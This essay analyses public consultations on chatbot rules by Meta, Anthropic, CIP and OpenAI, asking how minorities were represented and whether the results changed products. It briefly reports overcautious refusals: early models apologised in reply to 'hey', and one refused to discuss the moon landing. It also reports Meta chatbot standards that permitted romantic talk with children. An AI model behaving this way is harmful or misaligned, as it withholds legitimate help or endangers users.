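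Participants also objected mainly to concealment when they considered human-like chatbots. After deliberation, majorities in all four countries accepted chatbots that were as human-like as possible if users were informed, and no more than 24% accepted them if users were not. Majorities also accepted a chatbot that uses conversational tactics to get informed users to express their "deepest thoughts and feelings" so that it can support them. That could help a gay teenager with nobody else to talk to, but it could also produce a written record that a parent might find. At least 78% of participants in every country supported the use of past conversations if users were informed and could see and delete them.

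BIT reports that participants in Spain and Brazil strongly opposed romance with chatbots, but doesn't give their reasons. Chang and colleagues left the arguments to later reports. A developer would need to know whether the vote came from worry about lonely people becoming dependent on a product or from moral disapproval of unusual relationships.

### What deliberation changed

The largest shifts in participants' views on the proposals were about 16 points. Broxmeyer says that perspectives changed "by as much as 20.5%" on some questions, often towards consensus, but that figure seems to come from a question about knowledge. Chang and colleagues report a 20.5-point rise in the share of Germans who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (make things up).

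Some of those shifts might have happened without any deliberation, for instance because of news about AI. Chang and colleagues therefore compared the average ratings of participants and the control group:

effect of the forum = participants' change in rating − control group's change in rating

One proposal was that all chatbots may give potentially offensive responses if users are informed. In Brazil, participants' average rating of this proposal fell by 0.51 points on the ten-point scale, while the control group's rose by 0.14. The estimated effect of the forum is therefore a statistically significant fall of 0.65 points.

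Chang and colleagues made 144 such comparisons, covering 36 proposals in four countries, and 30 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about seven, so the forum probably changed some opinions. But any single result that is only just significant could be due to chance.

Deliberation had little clear effect on attitudes to offence. Of the 16 results for the four proposals in the table on offence, only one, from Brazil, differs significantly from the control group. People became less likely to answer "do not know", which can look like agreement. In Germany, support for the inoffensive default rose by almost five points and opposition rose by seven, so discussion seems to have helped people take sides rather than agree.

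The results on marginalised groups are more encouraging. Relative to the control group, ratings of the proposals with the protective condition rose in seven of eight cases, significantly so for local organisations in Germany and national ones in Spain. The American ratings rose by 11 and 13 points, but these increases were not significantly different from the control group's changes. Support for drawing on local organisations regardless of their record also rose by eight points in the United States, so Americans did not simply become more protective. Still, there is no sign that discussing these proposals made majorities more hostile to minorities.

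Only the German results on romance differ significantly. Participants there became more accepting of romance for informed users and slightly less supportive of limiting chatbots to friendship. But before the forum they were much more opposed to romance than the German control group, with an average rating of 3.8 against 4.8. If some of that gap arose by chance in the first survey, it would have narrowed even without the discussions, and the estimate exaggerates their effect.

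### The 2024 forum

For its October 2024 forum, Meta chose countries where attitudes to minorities might have mattered much more. Meta (2024) said that India, Turkey, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and South Africa would take part because discussions about innovation had historically underrepresented such regions. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants, which is consistent with Chang and colleagues, who report "nearly 900" and a control group of 1,033. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* rounds this up to "roughly 1,000". The five countries averaged about 177 participants each, less than half the 2023 average.

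The forum followed the same method, with briefings that listed benefits and drawbacks. Participants in each country deliberated separately, in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic. The subject had changed from chatbots to AI agents. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a brief from Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses the lab, summarises the 19 proposals. The summaries from Stanford and Meta paraphrase the proposals and give the direction of opinion but not the level of support in each country, so they allow only a loose comparison with 2023.

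| Subject | What participants preferred in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Memory of past behaviour and preferences | Agents that let users make active choices, over a default setting or a single request |
| Personalised answers | Agents that ask clarifying questions before they respond |
| Local culture | Agents tailored to a culture or region, over standardised ones |
| Human-like behaviour | Agents that respond to emotional cues, with users informed |
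| Relationships with other people | Help from an agent when the other person knows about it |

These preferences resemble the 2023 results on human-like behaviour and relationships, with the same emphasis on informing people. The summaries don't mention a proposal about romance with an agent. Stanford CDDRL reports that deliberation made participants less likely to believe that people will feel less lonely with AI. In 2023, agreement with almost the same statement rose slightly or substantially in every country, so the two sets of participants may have ended with different views of AI companionship.

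The preference for cultural tailoring matters most to minorities, but it is easy to overinterpret. One Nigerian participant might want harmless tailoring, such as an agent that understands Nigerian English, knows the public holidays and doesn't assume that everyone shops at American supermarkets. Another might want the agent to share the country's prevailing view of homosexuality. Both would choose a tailored agent over a standardised one, and the summaries don't distinguish between them.

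"Cultural" and "regional" tailoring can also differ. Northern Nigeria is mostly Muslim and the south mostly Christian, so an agent that follows a national norm would treat one region as the exception. An agent that follows regional norms would suit most people in both regions, but not a Christian in the north.

In 2023 participants could support local perspectives on the condition that these did not marginalise anyone, and majorities in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States did so. The summaries of the 2024 forum mention no such condition, though participants in Saudi Arabia or Nigeria might well have backed one. If the organisers did not offer it, the preference for tailored agents is not evidence that people wanted tailoring at a minority's expense.

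Personalisation could partly offset the risk, because a personalised agent adapts to the user rather than to the people around them. But it would learn about a gay man in Riyadh by remembering its conversations with him, and those memories could put him in danger in a country that punishes homosexuality. The participants' preference for active choices about memory therefore benefits such users, even if nobody had them in mind.

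### General principles and difficult cases

Neither the 2023 proposals that Chang and colleagues reproduce nor the summaries of the 2024 proposals mention homosexuality, a religion or political dissent. A majority in Saudi Arabia or Nigeria might or might not have wanted agents to refuse questions about homosexuality or leaving Islam, but the forum could not have recorded this without a proposal on the subject. The next forum, in November 2025, also had a broad agenda. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, it asked how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them.

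The organisers have a reasonable case for asking general questions. Broxmeyer explains that Meta designs its forums around principles so that the results can inform long-term approaches even as the technology changes quickly. A vote on how one version of a chatbot should answer one question might be useless within a year. Meta also looks for topics that are significant, difficult and broad enough to affect a whole category of governance, not just a single product. Meta and Stanford did move from basic principles in 2023 towards more specific trade-offs in 2024, such as the benefits and risks of personalisation.

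But asking whether chatbots should follow local opinion when it is hostile to a minority would meet all three of Meta's criteria. The question is important and hard, it applies to every product that answers questions, and it would stay relevant for longer than most of the agenda. The 2023 forum covered romance in specific terms, so a preference for general principles doesn't fully explain the omission.

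A better defence, though the organisers don't offer it, is that such a question could have put people at risk, because participants talked by video with strangers from their own country. A gay participant in Saudi Arabia could hardly have argued openly for a chatbot that discusses homosexuality, and even a heterosexual participant might have worried about who was listening. The discussion would then have been one-sided, and any change in opinion afterwards would have meant very little.

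That is a good reason to keep the subject out of group discussions in some countries, but not in Spain or Germany. Even in the riskier countries, the organisers could have asked a carefully worded general question about local norms and unpopular minorities, much like the 2023 protective condition, without requiring anyone to discuss their own life.

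## Can the published results show what minorities themselves thought?

The published results cannot show what sexual or political minorities thought, because the organisers' published lists of participants' traits don't include sexuality or political allegiance. Only the list for the Global Dialogues includes religion, and CIP's summaries don't break down any answers by it. Even if the organisers had recorded all these traits, they would often have had too few minority participants to learn much from a breakdown.

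### What the organisers recorded

| Exercise | Traits recorded | Published breakdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and CIP, 2023 | Age, gender, income, geography | None |
| Global Dialogues, from 2025 | Country, gender, age, religion, urban or rural home | Some by region, age and urban or rural home; none by religion in the summaries |
| Meta and Stanford, 2023 | Country, gender, age, education, chatbot use; race in the United States | By country, gender, age, education and chatbot use |

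Stanford CDDRL describes the participants in Meta's 2024 forum by age, gender, education and whether they live in a city or the countryside. CIP sorted Americans by political allegiance, but only in its separate project on political bias in AI models.

Breaking down Meta's 2023 results by age reveals a divide between generations that a developer would have missed by looking only at the totals. Chang and colleagues report that, before deliberation, Americans aged 44 and under were 20 to 40 percentage points more favourable than older Americans to romance with chatbots and two related proposals.

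Some of these comparisons need checking. Chang and colleagues put support for potentially offensive chatbots at around 60% among German men and 35% among German women. Those figures would average about 47%, but their German totals for these proposals range from 33% to 45%. Perhaps the breakdown leaves out people who had no opinion.

Chang and colleagues had data on race in the United States but did not compare racial groups. For gender, they compared only men and women, although eight of the 393 American participants were non-binary.

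### Why Anthropic's exercise has no breakdown

Huang and colleagues did not analyse votes by demographic group, mainly because they wanted to protect participants' privacy. For the same reason, they collected no names and identified people only by a random ID. The other main reason was that they didn't want to claim that participants "spoke for" particular groups, or to draw attention to differences between groups. They felt the project could do without such an analysis.

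The organisers' caution about speaking for groups is partly justified. If 50 Muslims join a survey panel, other Muslims haven't chosen them as representatives, and a headline about what "Muslims want from AI" would be easy to misuse. But the organisers could have published how such participants voted without claiming that they represented anyone else.

Huang and colleagues also draw conclusions about groups they did not examine. They call the high agreement "particularly noteworthy given the participants' diverse backgrounds" and add that low polarisation reduces the risk that subgroups will reject the principles because they feel unrepresented. They could know this about a social minority only by comparing its votes with everyone else's.

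The paper concedes elsewhere that a demographic analysis "may be a highly beneficial direction", for example to ensure adequate representation of marginalised voices. I give this concession more weight than the privacy argument. Privacy is a good reason not to publish results for tiny groups, but the organisers could have checked privately whether any large group had voted very differently.

However, this decision probably made little difference for religious and sexual minorities. A breakdown by age, gender, income and geography would have shown whether poorer participants supported the seed statement on marginalised communities, but not whether gay or Muslim participants did. It also would not have covered race, on which the organisers had no data.

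### How many people a breakdown needs

The usual margin of error for a percentage is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(share who agree × share who don't ÷ number of people)

If half of a group of 50 agree with a statement, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50), or about 14 percentage points either way. The group's true level of agreement could be anywhere from 36% to 64%. The formula assumes a random sample, so the uncertainty in an online panel is probably larger.

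| Group | People | Margin if half agree |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the voters on an average statement in Anthropic's exercise | 7 | ±37 points |
| Non-binary Americans in Meta's 2023 forum | 8 | ±35 points |
| 5% of an average country's participants in Meta's 2024 forum | 9 | ±33 points |
| 5% of a Global Dialogue with 1,000 people | 50 | ±14 points |
| 5% of the first seven Global Dialogues combined | 376 | ±5 points |

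Anthropic's exercise has the fewest votes per statement because each participant voted on only a fraction of the statements. The average statement received at most about 139 votes, so a group making up 5% of the participants would have cast about seven of them. Even if all seven had disagreed with a rule, disagreement across the whole group could have been as low as 59%.

For comparison, the polling company HarrisX's *Global Faith and Media Index* (2022) draws on 9,489 online interviews, including 1,198 with Muslims. HarrisX gives a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points for Muslims. For a margin of five points, an organiser would need about 385 members of a group. If the group makes up 5% of the population, a proportional sample would need about 7,700 participants to include that many.

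Results for smaller groups can rest on very few people. Chang and colleagues report that Spaniards with only a primary education were 30 to 40 points less supportive of predictable chatbots than others were. By their figures, this group made up 0.98% of the 414 Spanish participants, or four people, though another of their tables gives 1.5%, or about six. With four people, one person's opinion moves the result by 25 points, so the gap means almost nothing.

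It was therefore sensible not to publish separate results for the eight non-binary Americans. Publishing them could also have compromised the participants' privacy. If all eight had opposed a proposal, anyone who knew that one of them had taken part would have learned that person's answer.

Small numbers are a weaker excuse in the Global Dialogues, because a group of 50 people is enough to reveal a severe conflict. If 45 of them opposed a rule that most other participants supported, then very likely at least 78% of the wider group they came from would oppose it too. CIP could find a conflict this large in a single round, though it would miss a difference of ten points.

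### Local minorities in a global sample

A worldwide breakdown by religion would still show little about what religious minorities think, because most people live where their religion is common. A global figure for Muslims would mostly reflect Muslims in Indonesia and Pakistan, whose views may have little in common with those of Muslims in Germany.

The relevant groups are combinations of country and religion, and each has very few participants. A Global Dialogue has about 1,000 participants from about 60 countries, or roughly 18 per country. A religion with 5% of a country's population would have about one member in the average national sample. Combining seven rounds would raise this to about six.

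Weighting cannot make up for having few or no members of a minority in the sample. To weight a sample, an analyst multiplies each person's answer by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If a group makes up 5% of the population but only 1% of the sample, each member's answer counts five times. This corrects the group's share of the overall result, but any unusual answers among those few members also count five times. If the group has no members in the sample, there are no answers to weight.

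Analysts express this loss as an effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise. The Collective Intelligence Project's website for the representativeness index lists an average effective sample size of 241 for Global Dialogues weighted by country and religion. With this weighting, the margin of error for the whole sample rises from about three points to about six. The website also lists an eighth round with 904 participants, fewer than any earlier round, so the newest data don't solve the problem of small samples.

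CIP's index also uses only seven broad religious categories. A Shia Muslim in Saudi Arabia belongs to a religious minority, but the index puts him in the same Muslim category as his Sunni neighbours. A breakdown by these categories would not show a conflict between Sunni and Shia Muslims.

### Who never joins a panel

A sample can have the right share of women, young people and Hindus and still be misleading. Hadfield and Konya acknowledge this about their own index. If the Hindus who join online panels differ from those who don't, including the right share of Hindus will not remove the bias.

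People could drop out of the exercises at several stages. In Meta's 2023 forum, fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov interviewed went on to take part, and only 39% of those invited to the discussions did so. YouGov's panels are also opt-in, so even the people it first interviewed had chosen to answer surveys. Somebody who expects hostility from strangers might well decline a weekend of video discussions. If gay people declined more often than others, YouGov's weighting would not have corrected for this.

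For the Global Dialogues, Prolific stratified the sample by sex and country in regions where it had many people available. In regions where people were harder to reach, anyone from any country there could join on a first-come, first-served basis. This is practical, but it favours people with free time and a good internet connection. A religious minority in a poor rural area could easily have no members in the sample.

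The data generally include few rural people. Hadfield and Konya find that weighting by country and by whether people live in urban or rural areas reduces the average effective sample to about 96 people. They attribute this to the severe underrepresentation of rural people in online surveys.

### What people may not disclose

Organisers can only count the members of a minority who identify themselves. Gay participants in Saudi Arabia or Nigeria have reason to lie to a survey company about their sexuality or leave the question blank. People who no longer believe in Islam have the same reason to hide it in countries that punish leaving the religion. A promise of confidentiality may not persuade them to answer truthfully, since they can't check who will see the data.

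In the Global Dialogues, participants would have to trust Prolific and Remesh as well as the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP). Prolific pays the participants, so a person who is anonymous to CIP may not be anonymous to Prolific. Even without names, a combination of details in the public dataset, such as country, age, gender, religion and living in a rural area, could identify someone, especially in a country with few participants.

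When some members of a minority don't identify themselves, the group looks smaller and the results can also misrepresent its opinions. In an invented example, 50 participants are gay but only 20 say so. All 20 oppose a restriction on discussing homosexuality, while only 15 of the other 30 do. A breakdown by sexual orientation would show 100% opposition among gay participants, when the true figure is 70%. This could happen if people who feel safe enough to identify themselves also feel freer to object.

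People also understand questions about religion differently. *Assessing religion and spirituality in a cross-cultural sample* (2023), which describes how researchers developed such questions for a study in 22 countries, calls religion and spirituality "notoriously difficult to assess" across cultures. A man who no longer believes might still call himself a Muslim because he was born into a Muslim family or because the state registers him as one. His answers would count as Muslim opinion, and a breakdown by religion would not show whether former believers disagreed with believers.

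Researchers can try to reach such people through anonymous online surveys, but even a large number of responses may yield little precision. GAMAAN (2020), a research group that studies opinion in Iran, collected 39,981 responses to a survey on religion. It put the effective sample at 1,911, less than 5% of the total. The same proportional loss would leave an exercise with 1,000 participants with an effective sample of about 48, too few for precise estimates.

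This means an organiser should not treat a low count of gay or non-religious participants as the true number, though it does not show how many participants in the AI exercises hid a trait.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is oversampling, which means recruiting more members of a small group than its share of the population would justify. Hadfield and Konya propose a moderate version based on square roots:

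group's target share = √(its population share) ÷ sum of the square roots of all groups' shares

With a minority of 5% and a majority of 95%, the minority's target share of the sample is 0.224 ÷ (0.224 + 0.975), or about 19%. A sample of 1,000 would then include 187 minority participants instead of 50, and the margin of error for the minority would fall from 14 points to seven. After weighting to restore the correct balance, the overall margin of error would rise only from 3.1 to 3.3 points.

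That trade-off is statistically worthwhile, but CIP does not appear to have made it for religion. Hadfield and Konya scored its fifth round at 0.813 against the world's actual religious mix and only 0.745 against the square-root target.

Recruitment would be the main expense. To find 187 members of a 5% minority, a company would have to screen about 3,740 people, unless it already knew who belonged. Members would also have to disclose the trait. Someone must also choose which minorities to oversample, since no exercise can oversample them all. The Global Centre for Pluralism's *Pluralism Perceptions Survey* recruits set numbers from a country's diversity groups where possible, and otherwise gives priority to the national sample.

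Oversampling would also complicate a Polis vote. Polis counts each vote equally, so 187 minority participants would have almost four times their proportional influence on the agreement rates and might change the opinion groups. The organisers could weight the votes afterwards, or use the extra participants' votes only for a breakdown by group.

Combining rounds of the Global Dialogues would be much cheaper, because CIP already has the data. For a religion with 5% of the participants, seven rounds would give a margin of error of about five percentage points. This works only for questions that CIP has asked in several rounds, and opinions may change between rounds.

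Better anonymity could encourage participants to disclose their sexuality or religion. Organisers could make these questions optional, store the answers separately from payment records, and publish results only for groups above a minimum size. The smallest minorities would then be missing from the published results, although organisers could still look for signs of a serious conflict.

Survey researchers also use a method called randomised response, which protects people even from the organiser. Each participant privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true, but the organiser can estimate the share of people with the trait:

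estimated share = 2 × share who answered "yes" − 1

If 5% of 1,000 participants are gay, about 52.5% will answer "yes". The margin of error on the final estimate is about six percentage points, so the organiser could not be confident that the sample contained any gay people. The method also doesn't reveal who they are, so their views can't be separated out in an ordinary breakdown. It would be useful for checking whether a very large sample was missing a minority, but not for learning what that minority thought about chatbots.

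Separate sessions would better show what minorities themselves think. Participedia, a database of public participation projects, describes a series of citizens' dialogues called We, the Internet that aimed to include minorities and people without internet access. Local partners could add ethnicity or religion to the recruitment criteria, with approval from the organiser, Missions Publiques. An AI company could similarly ask a local group to recruit gay or Muslim participants for a discussion among themselves. The participants could then explain how a rule would affect them without first having to persuade outsiders.

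Such a session would cost more per person and would not produce a reliable percentage, because people in contact with a local group may differ from those who aren't. In countries that punish homosexuality, attending could expose someone, so written and anonymous participation would be safer. Before recruiting anyone, the organisers should decide what to do if a session of 20 people rejects a rule that most of the main sample approved. Participants who take a risk to explain their objections deserve to know whether those objections can change the rule.

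## What did developers do with the public's answers?

As far as the companies have disclosed, the public's answers have changed very little in their products. Anthropic took one principle, on disability, from its exercise with CIP. After a further exercise of its own in 2025, OpenAI agreed to reword a rule on political content, declined one popular proposal and postponed another. Meta promises that its forums inform its decisions, but it is unclear which chatbot rules, if any, changed as a result. None of the published results showed a majority that wanted to restrict a sexual or religious minority, so no company had to overrule one.

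### Two models with different constitutions

Huang and colleagues trained two models, one with the public's constitution and the other with Anthropic's. Both were about the size of Claude Instant, a smaller version of Claude. They had the same training data, settings, number of training steps and prompts, so any difference in behaviour should come from the constitutions.

| Test | What it measures | Model with the public's constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
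|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Language understanding and knowledge | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness | Preferences of human raters | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness | Preferences of human raters | 0 | 22 |
| BBQ | Social stereotypes | Lower bias in all nine categories | Higher bias in all nine |
| OpinionQA | Similarity to Americans' survey answers | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | 2 to 3 points higher |

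The scores from human raters use the Elo system. A gap of 22 points means that raters would prefer the response from the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time, a difference ordinary users would hardly notice. The paper describes the difference as only just statistically significant, while Huang and colleagues reported no significant difference in the 2023 announcement.

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, matters more to minorities. It consists of questions about short scenes that leave out the information needed to answer them. In an invented example, a Muslim and a Christian are waiting at an airport, and the question is which of them is dangerous. The scene gives no evidence about either person, so a model that picks the Muslim is relying on a stereotype.

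The model with the public's constitution showed less bias on age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. The largest reductions were for disability and physical appearance. The organisers call the overall difference "clear but small" in the announcement. The later paper makes the stronger claim that the result "validates" the ability of public participation to reduce bias.

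The earlier wording fits the evidence better. If the constitutions made no difference and each category were an independent coin toss, the public's constitution would do better in all nine only once in 512 attempts. But the nine results come from the same two models, so they aren't independent. If one model happened to become slightly more cautious in training, it could easily have done better in every category.

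A model that always answered "can't tell" would show no bias on such questions, but it might still be useless to a gay user who wanted advice, or rude to a Muslim user.

It's also hard to tell which principles reduced the bias. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's emphasis on accessibility explains the larger improvement on disability. A similar explanation could work for sexual orientation, which the public's list names and Anthropic's doesn't. But bias also fell for gender identity, which neither list names as a ground of discrimination, so general principles about impartiality may explain much of the reduction.

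### Political opinions and refusals

OpinionQA compares a model's answers with Americans' answers to the same questions in Pew Research Center surveys. The model with the public's constitution was less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, than the other model. Both models were closer to liberals than to conservatives, and the public's constitution did not measurably change that tilt.

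The model trained on the public's rules scored lower on similarity to the public. Huang and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the model declining more often to give a subjective opinion. A refusal doesn't resemble anything a survey respondent would say, so it lowers the score. Participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, so they may well have preferred the refusals despite the lower score.

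The score doesn't measure whether a chatbot treats political minorities fairly, because a chatbot that imitated a group's prejudices would score well for that group. The test also places everyone on a single line from conservative to liberal, which makes it hard to identify anarchists or supporters of small religious parties.

The model with the public's constitution was more forthcoming on disputed questions with a factual answer. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. If this pattern extended to sexuality, the model might explain that homosexuality is not an illness but decline to say whether same-sex marriage is right. A gay teenager could find the explanation very helpful but the refusal rather cold. This is speculation, because the examples in the paper's main text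 don't cover sexuality, and two of the organisers had designed the prompts to bring out differences between the models.

### What the tests could have missed

A principle can affect training only if some of the prompts are relevant to it. If none of the training prompts involved religion, for example, the grader would apply the principle on accepting different religions to pairs of responses about topics such as weapons or theft, and the model would learn very little about religion. Huang and colleagues used the same prompts for both constitutions, which they later called "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may have had no relevant prompts.

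They also did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. BBQ doesn't test whether a chatbot explains adoption to a gay couple, discusses arguments against a religion with someone who wants to leave it, or gives a small party's policies the same care as a large one's. Huang and colleagues accept that automated tests may miss the harm they are meant to detect, and they recommend studying how people experience the two models.

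Some important choices were never part of a constitution. Early versions of both models were so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for previous harmful responses. The team fixed this by giving less weight to the training data on harmlessness. That weight affects how readily a chatbot refuses, which matters to any minority whose questions resemble sensitive ones. Anthropic's staff set the weight using human evaluations, without input from the 1,002 participants.

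### What reached Claude

Anthropic kept its own constitution for its products. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights, and it credited the research on Collective Constitutional AI. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies choose the values of their models, also highlights this addition.

Anthropic adopted one of the public's 75 principles for Claude 3, so public input did reach a product that many people use. But that principle doesn't concern a sexual, religious or political minority, and the company's statement about Claude 3 mentions no similar addition on sexual orientation. Huang and colleagues found that the public's constitution and Anthropic's own shared about half their concepts, so Anthropic already had some of the other 74 principles.

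Anthropic has since replaced its list with a much longer text, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. It lists several Claude models among the contributors. The acknowledgements include Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers but don't mention a public vote. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, the outside help came from experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy.

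In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed on contested political and moral questions. The public also wanted balanced information, but this is poor evidence of influence, because a company could easily write such a rule without public input. Anthropic calls the constitution the "final authority" on how it wants Claude to behave, and says that publishing it lets people give useful feedback. In the 2023 exercise, by contrast, the public's votes determined the text used to train a model.

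*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that the document's answer to who decides is "Anthropic decides". It also argues that such a thorough text appears to settle matters that should stay open to public debate. The first objection is accurate. The second seems weaker to me, because a detailed rule gives critics more to attack than a vague one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* similarly favours written constitutions, on the grounds that the public can understand and debate them more easily than the judgements of anonymous crowdworkers. A gay user, for example, can quote a published rule back at the company but can't vote on it.

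### OpenAI's survey about its Model Spec

OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which "defines how we want our AI models to behave" (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports how the company compared the Model Spec with public opinion.

1. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English.
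2. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses, explained their ranking and rated criteria for a good response. They could also write criteria of their own.
3. An AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec.
4. OpenAI looked for large gaps between the two sets of rankings. A researcher and an AI model separately drafted changes to the Spec that might close them.
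5. Staff reviewed the drafts, taking into account safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the survey could not measure.

People agreed with the AI model's rankings about 80% of the time, and OpenAI concluded that they largely agree with the Spec. That is a generous reading, because participants never read the Spec and were agreeing with one AI model's interpretation of it. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation, so the model's rankings might match people's even where the Spec gives little guidance.

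The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the report, gives the outcomes in the table, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes the same three outcomes.

| Proposal | Participants' view | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
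|---|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns | No figure given | Adopted | Clarifies an existing rule |
| Allow political content tailored to particular people or groups | "Many participants" in favour | Declined | Risk of political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | "A large share" in favour | Deferred | Needs more research and product work |

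The adopted wording should help supporters of small parties, because it applies to every party equally. It still bans exploiting the characteristics of a person or demographic group to manipulate them, so it also gives religious and sexual minorities some protection.

Refusing to produce tailored content has more mixed effects. A campaign could use such content to frighten Muslim voters away from the polls, but a small party could also use it to explain a policy to the few people who would benefit. OpenAI's caution seems right to me, since a large campaign can exploit individual targeting far more. It's unclear whether the company overruled a majority, because "many participants" could mean 40% or 70%.

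OpenAI had postponed allowing erotica, but by mid-October 2025, less than two months after the report, it had said it would allow erotic content in ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, answered critics by saying that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world". He defended freedom for adults, with precautions for younger users like those for R-rated films. The decision matched what many participants wanted, but OpenAI had intended to permit erotica before the survey, so the public may have had no influence on it.

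Adults of any orientation may want erotica, so these proposals did not single out a sexual minority. A ban would burden straight and gay users alike if OpenAI applied it evenly. It would become a minority issue if a filter flagged a story about two men kissing as erotic but not a similar story about a man and a woman.

### Whose criteria survived

OpenAI's work in 2025 focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) addressed this disagreement in *CoVal* by publishing the participants' criteria for each prompt. They released a full version with about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and a core version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. They say the core version often reflects "the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

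One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion requires relevant Islamic context and another rules out religious commentary unless the user requests it. The core version omits both and requires a culturally sensitive tone without praise or condemnation, cited facts and a mention of gender equality. This is a reasonable compromise, but it does not reflect the view of a participant who thought the answer made no sense without Islam.

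In another prompt, an imaginary manager wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Participants rated helping him within the law negatively, and the core version tells the chatbot to challenge sexist stereotypes. Women are not a minority in the sense used here, but the result suggests that a crowd can reject discrimination when it sees a concrete case. The published example doesn't show how many people contributed to each rating.

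The method gives a small minority very little weight. In the full version, each criterion that a response satisfies adds to its score:

contribution = average rating × fourth root of the number of people who rated it

Ratings run from −10 to 10. Everyone who saw the prompt, about 17 people on average, was asked to rate the organisers' criteria, but a participant who added a criterion was the only person to rate it. If 16 people give an organiser's criterion an average of 5, that average is multiplied by 2 and the criterion contributes 10. A criterion added by a gay participant can match that only if the participant gives it the maximum rating.

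Each prompt had 17 raters. If they were assigned at random, about 42% of prompts would have had no rater from a group making up 5% of the sample. For those prompts, the criteria that OpenAI wrote in advance would be the only ones likely to mention that group's concerns.

### Meta's promises and its rules

Unlike these exercises, Meta's forums offer no way to trace a vote to a resulting rule. Two events in 2025 provide a rough check on how much the forums restrained the company.

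In January 2025 Meta relaxed its policy on hateful conduct, which governs what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The new policy generally bans calling people mentally ill because of a protected characteristic, but it makes an exception for claims about gender or sexual orientation, so users may call gay and transgender people mentally ill. Meta presented the change as a defence of free expression and did not attribute it to a Community Forum. Its forums on AI were about chatbots and agents, and participants did not vote on such posts.

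In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set standards for the company's chatbots. The document allowed them to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children, and to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about children.

The standard on romance is hard to reconcile with the 2023 forum, where large majorities backed limiting AI to friendly companionship, with no exception for any age group. It isn't known whether the people who wrote the standards had read the forum's results.

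### Overriding, ignoring and never asking

Among these cases, OpenAI's decision on tailored political content comes closest to overriding a majority, which means knowing what most people want and deciding against it. The company gave a reason that outsiders can examine. They might object, for instance, that the ban also prevents a charity from writing to deaf voters about a disability bill.

A developer ignores a majority when it acts as though the result did not exist. Meta's standards on romance may be an example, or Meta may have deliberately overridden the majority without saying so. Outsiders cannot tell which. In either case, the participants who spent a weekend discussing the subject received no explanation.

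Meta did not ask the public before changing its rules on posts about gay and transgender people, and all the exercises left out most questions about homosexuality and religion, so on these issues there was no majority to override. Not asking is also the safest course for a company that expects an unwelcome answer, because nobody can later compare its decision with a vote.

Minorities could be worse off in any of these situations. If 78% of participants had asked for chatbots to stay silent about homosexuality, gay users would have good reason to hope that the company overrode the majority.

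### Should developers have the last word?

The best argument for letting developers decide is that somebody must be able to refuse a harmful rule. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that a constitution compiled purely from votes would also bind the people who were outvoted. The samples are too small, and too dependent on who joins online panels, to give a company a mandate to harm anyone.

OpenAI adds that participants judged each response in isolation. They could support erotica without thinking about children's safety or emotional dependence, or support tailored political messages without imagining millions of them. A company sees these problems across its whole product. It may also know that a chatbot can't reliably tell what a user intends, which would make some popular rules impossible to apply.

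The opposing argument is that a consultation means little if the company chooses the participants, writes the questions and keeps only the answers it likes. One test is whether public input ever made a company do something it had not already wanted to do. OpenAI's rewording clarified an existing rule, and its stance on erotica predated the survey. Anthropic's disability principle is the best candidate, but it probably faced little opposition inside the company.

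OpenAI also says that it is less likely to adopt public proposals for rules near the top of its hierarchy of instructions, especially at the platform level. Users can't switch those rules off, so they matter most to a minority that a rule treats badly. There are sound safety reasons for protecting such rules from a popular vote, but this gives the public the least influence over the rules that individuals can't opt out of. OpenAI has since said that it is investing in collective alignment to help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. That is a large claim, because the company makes the final decision in this process.

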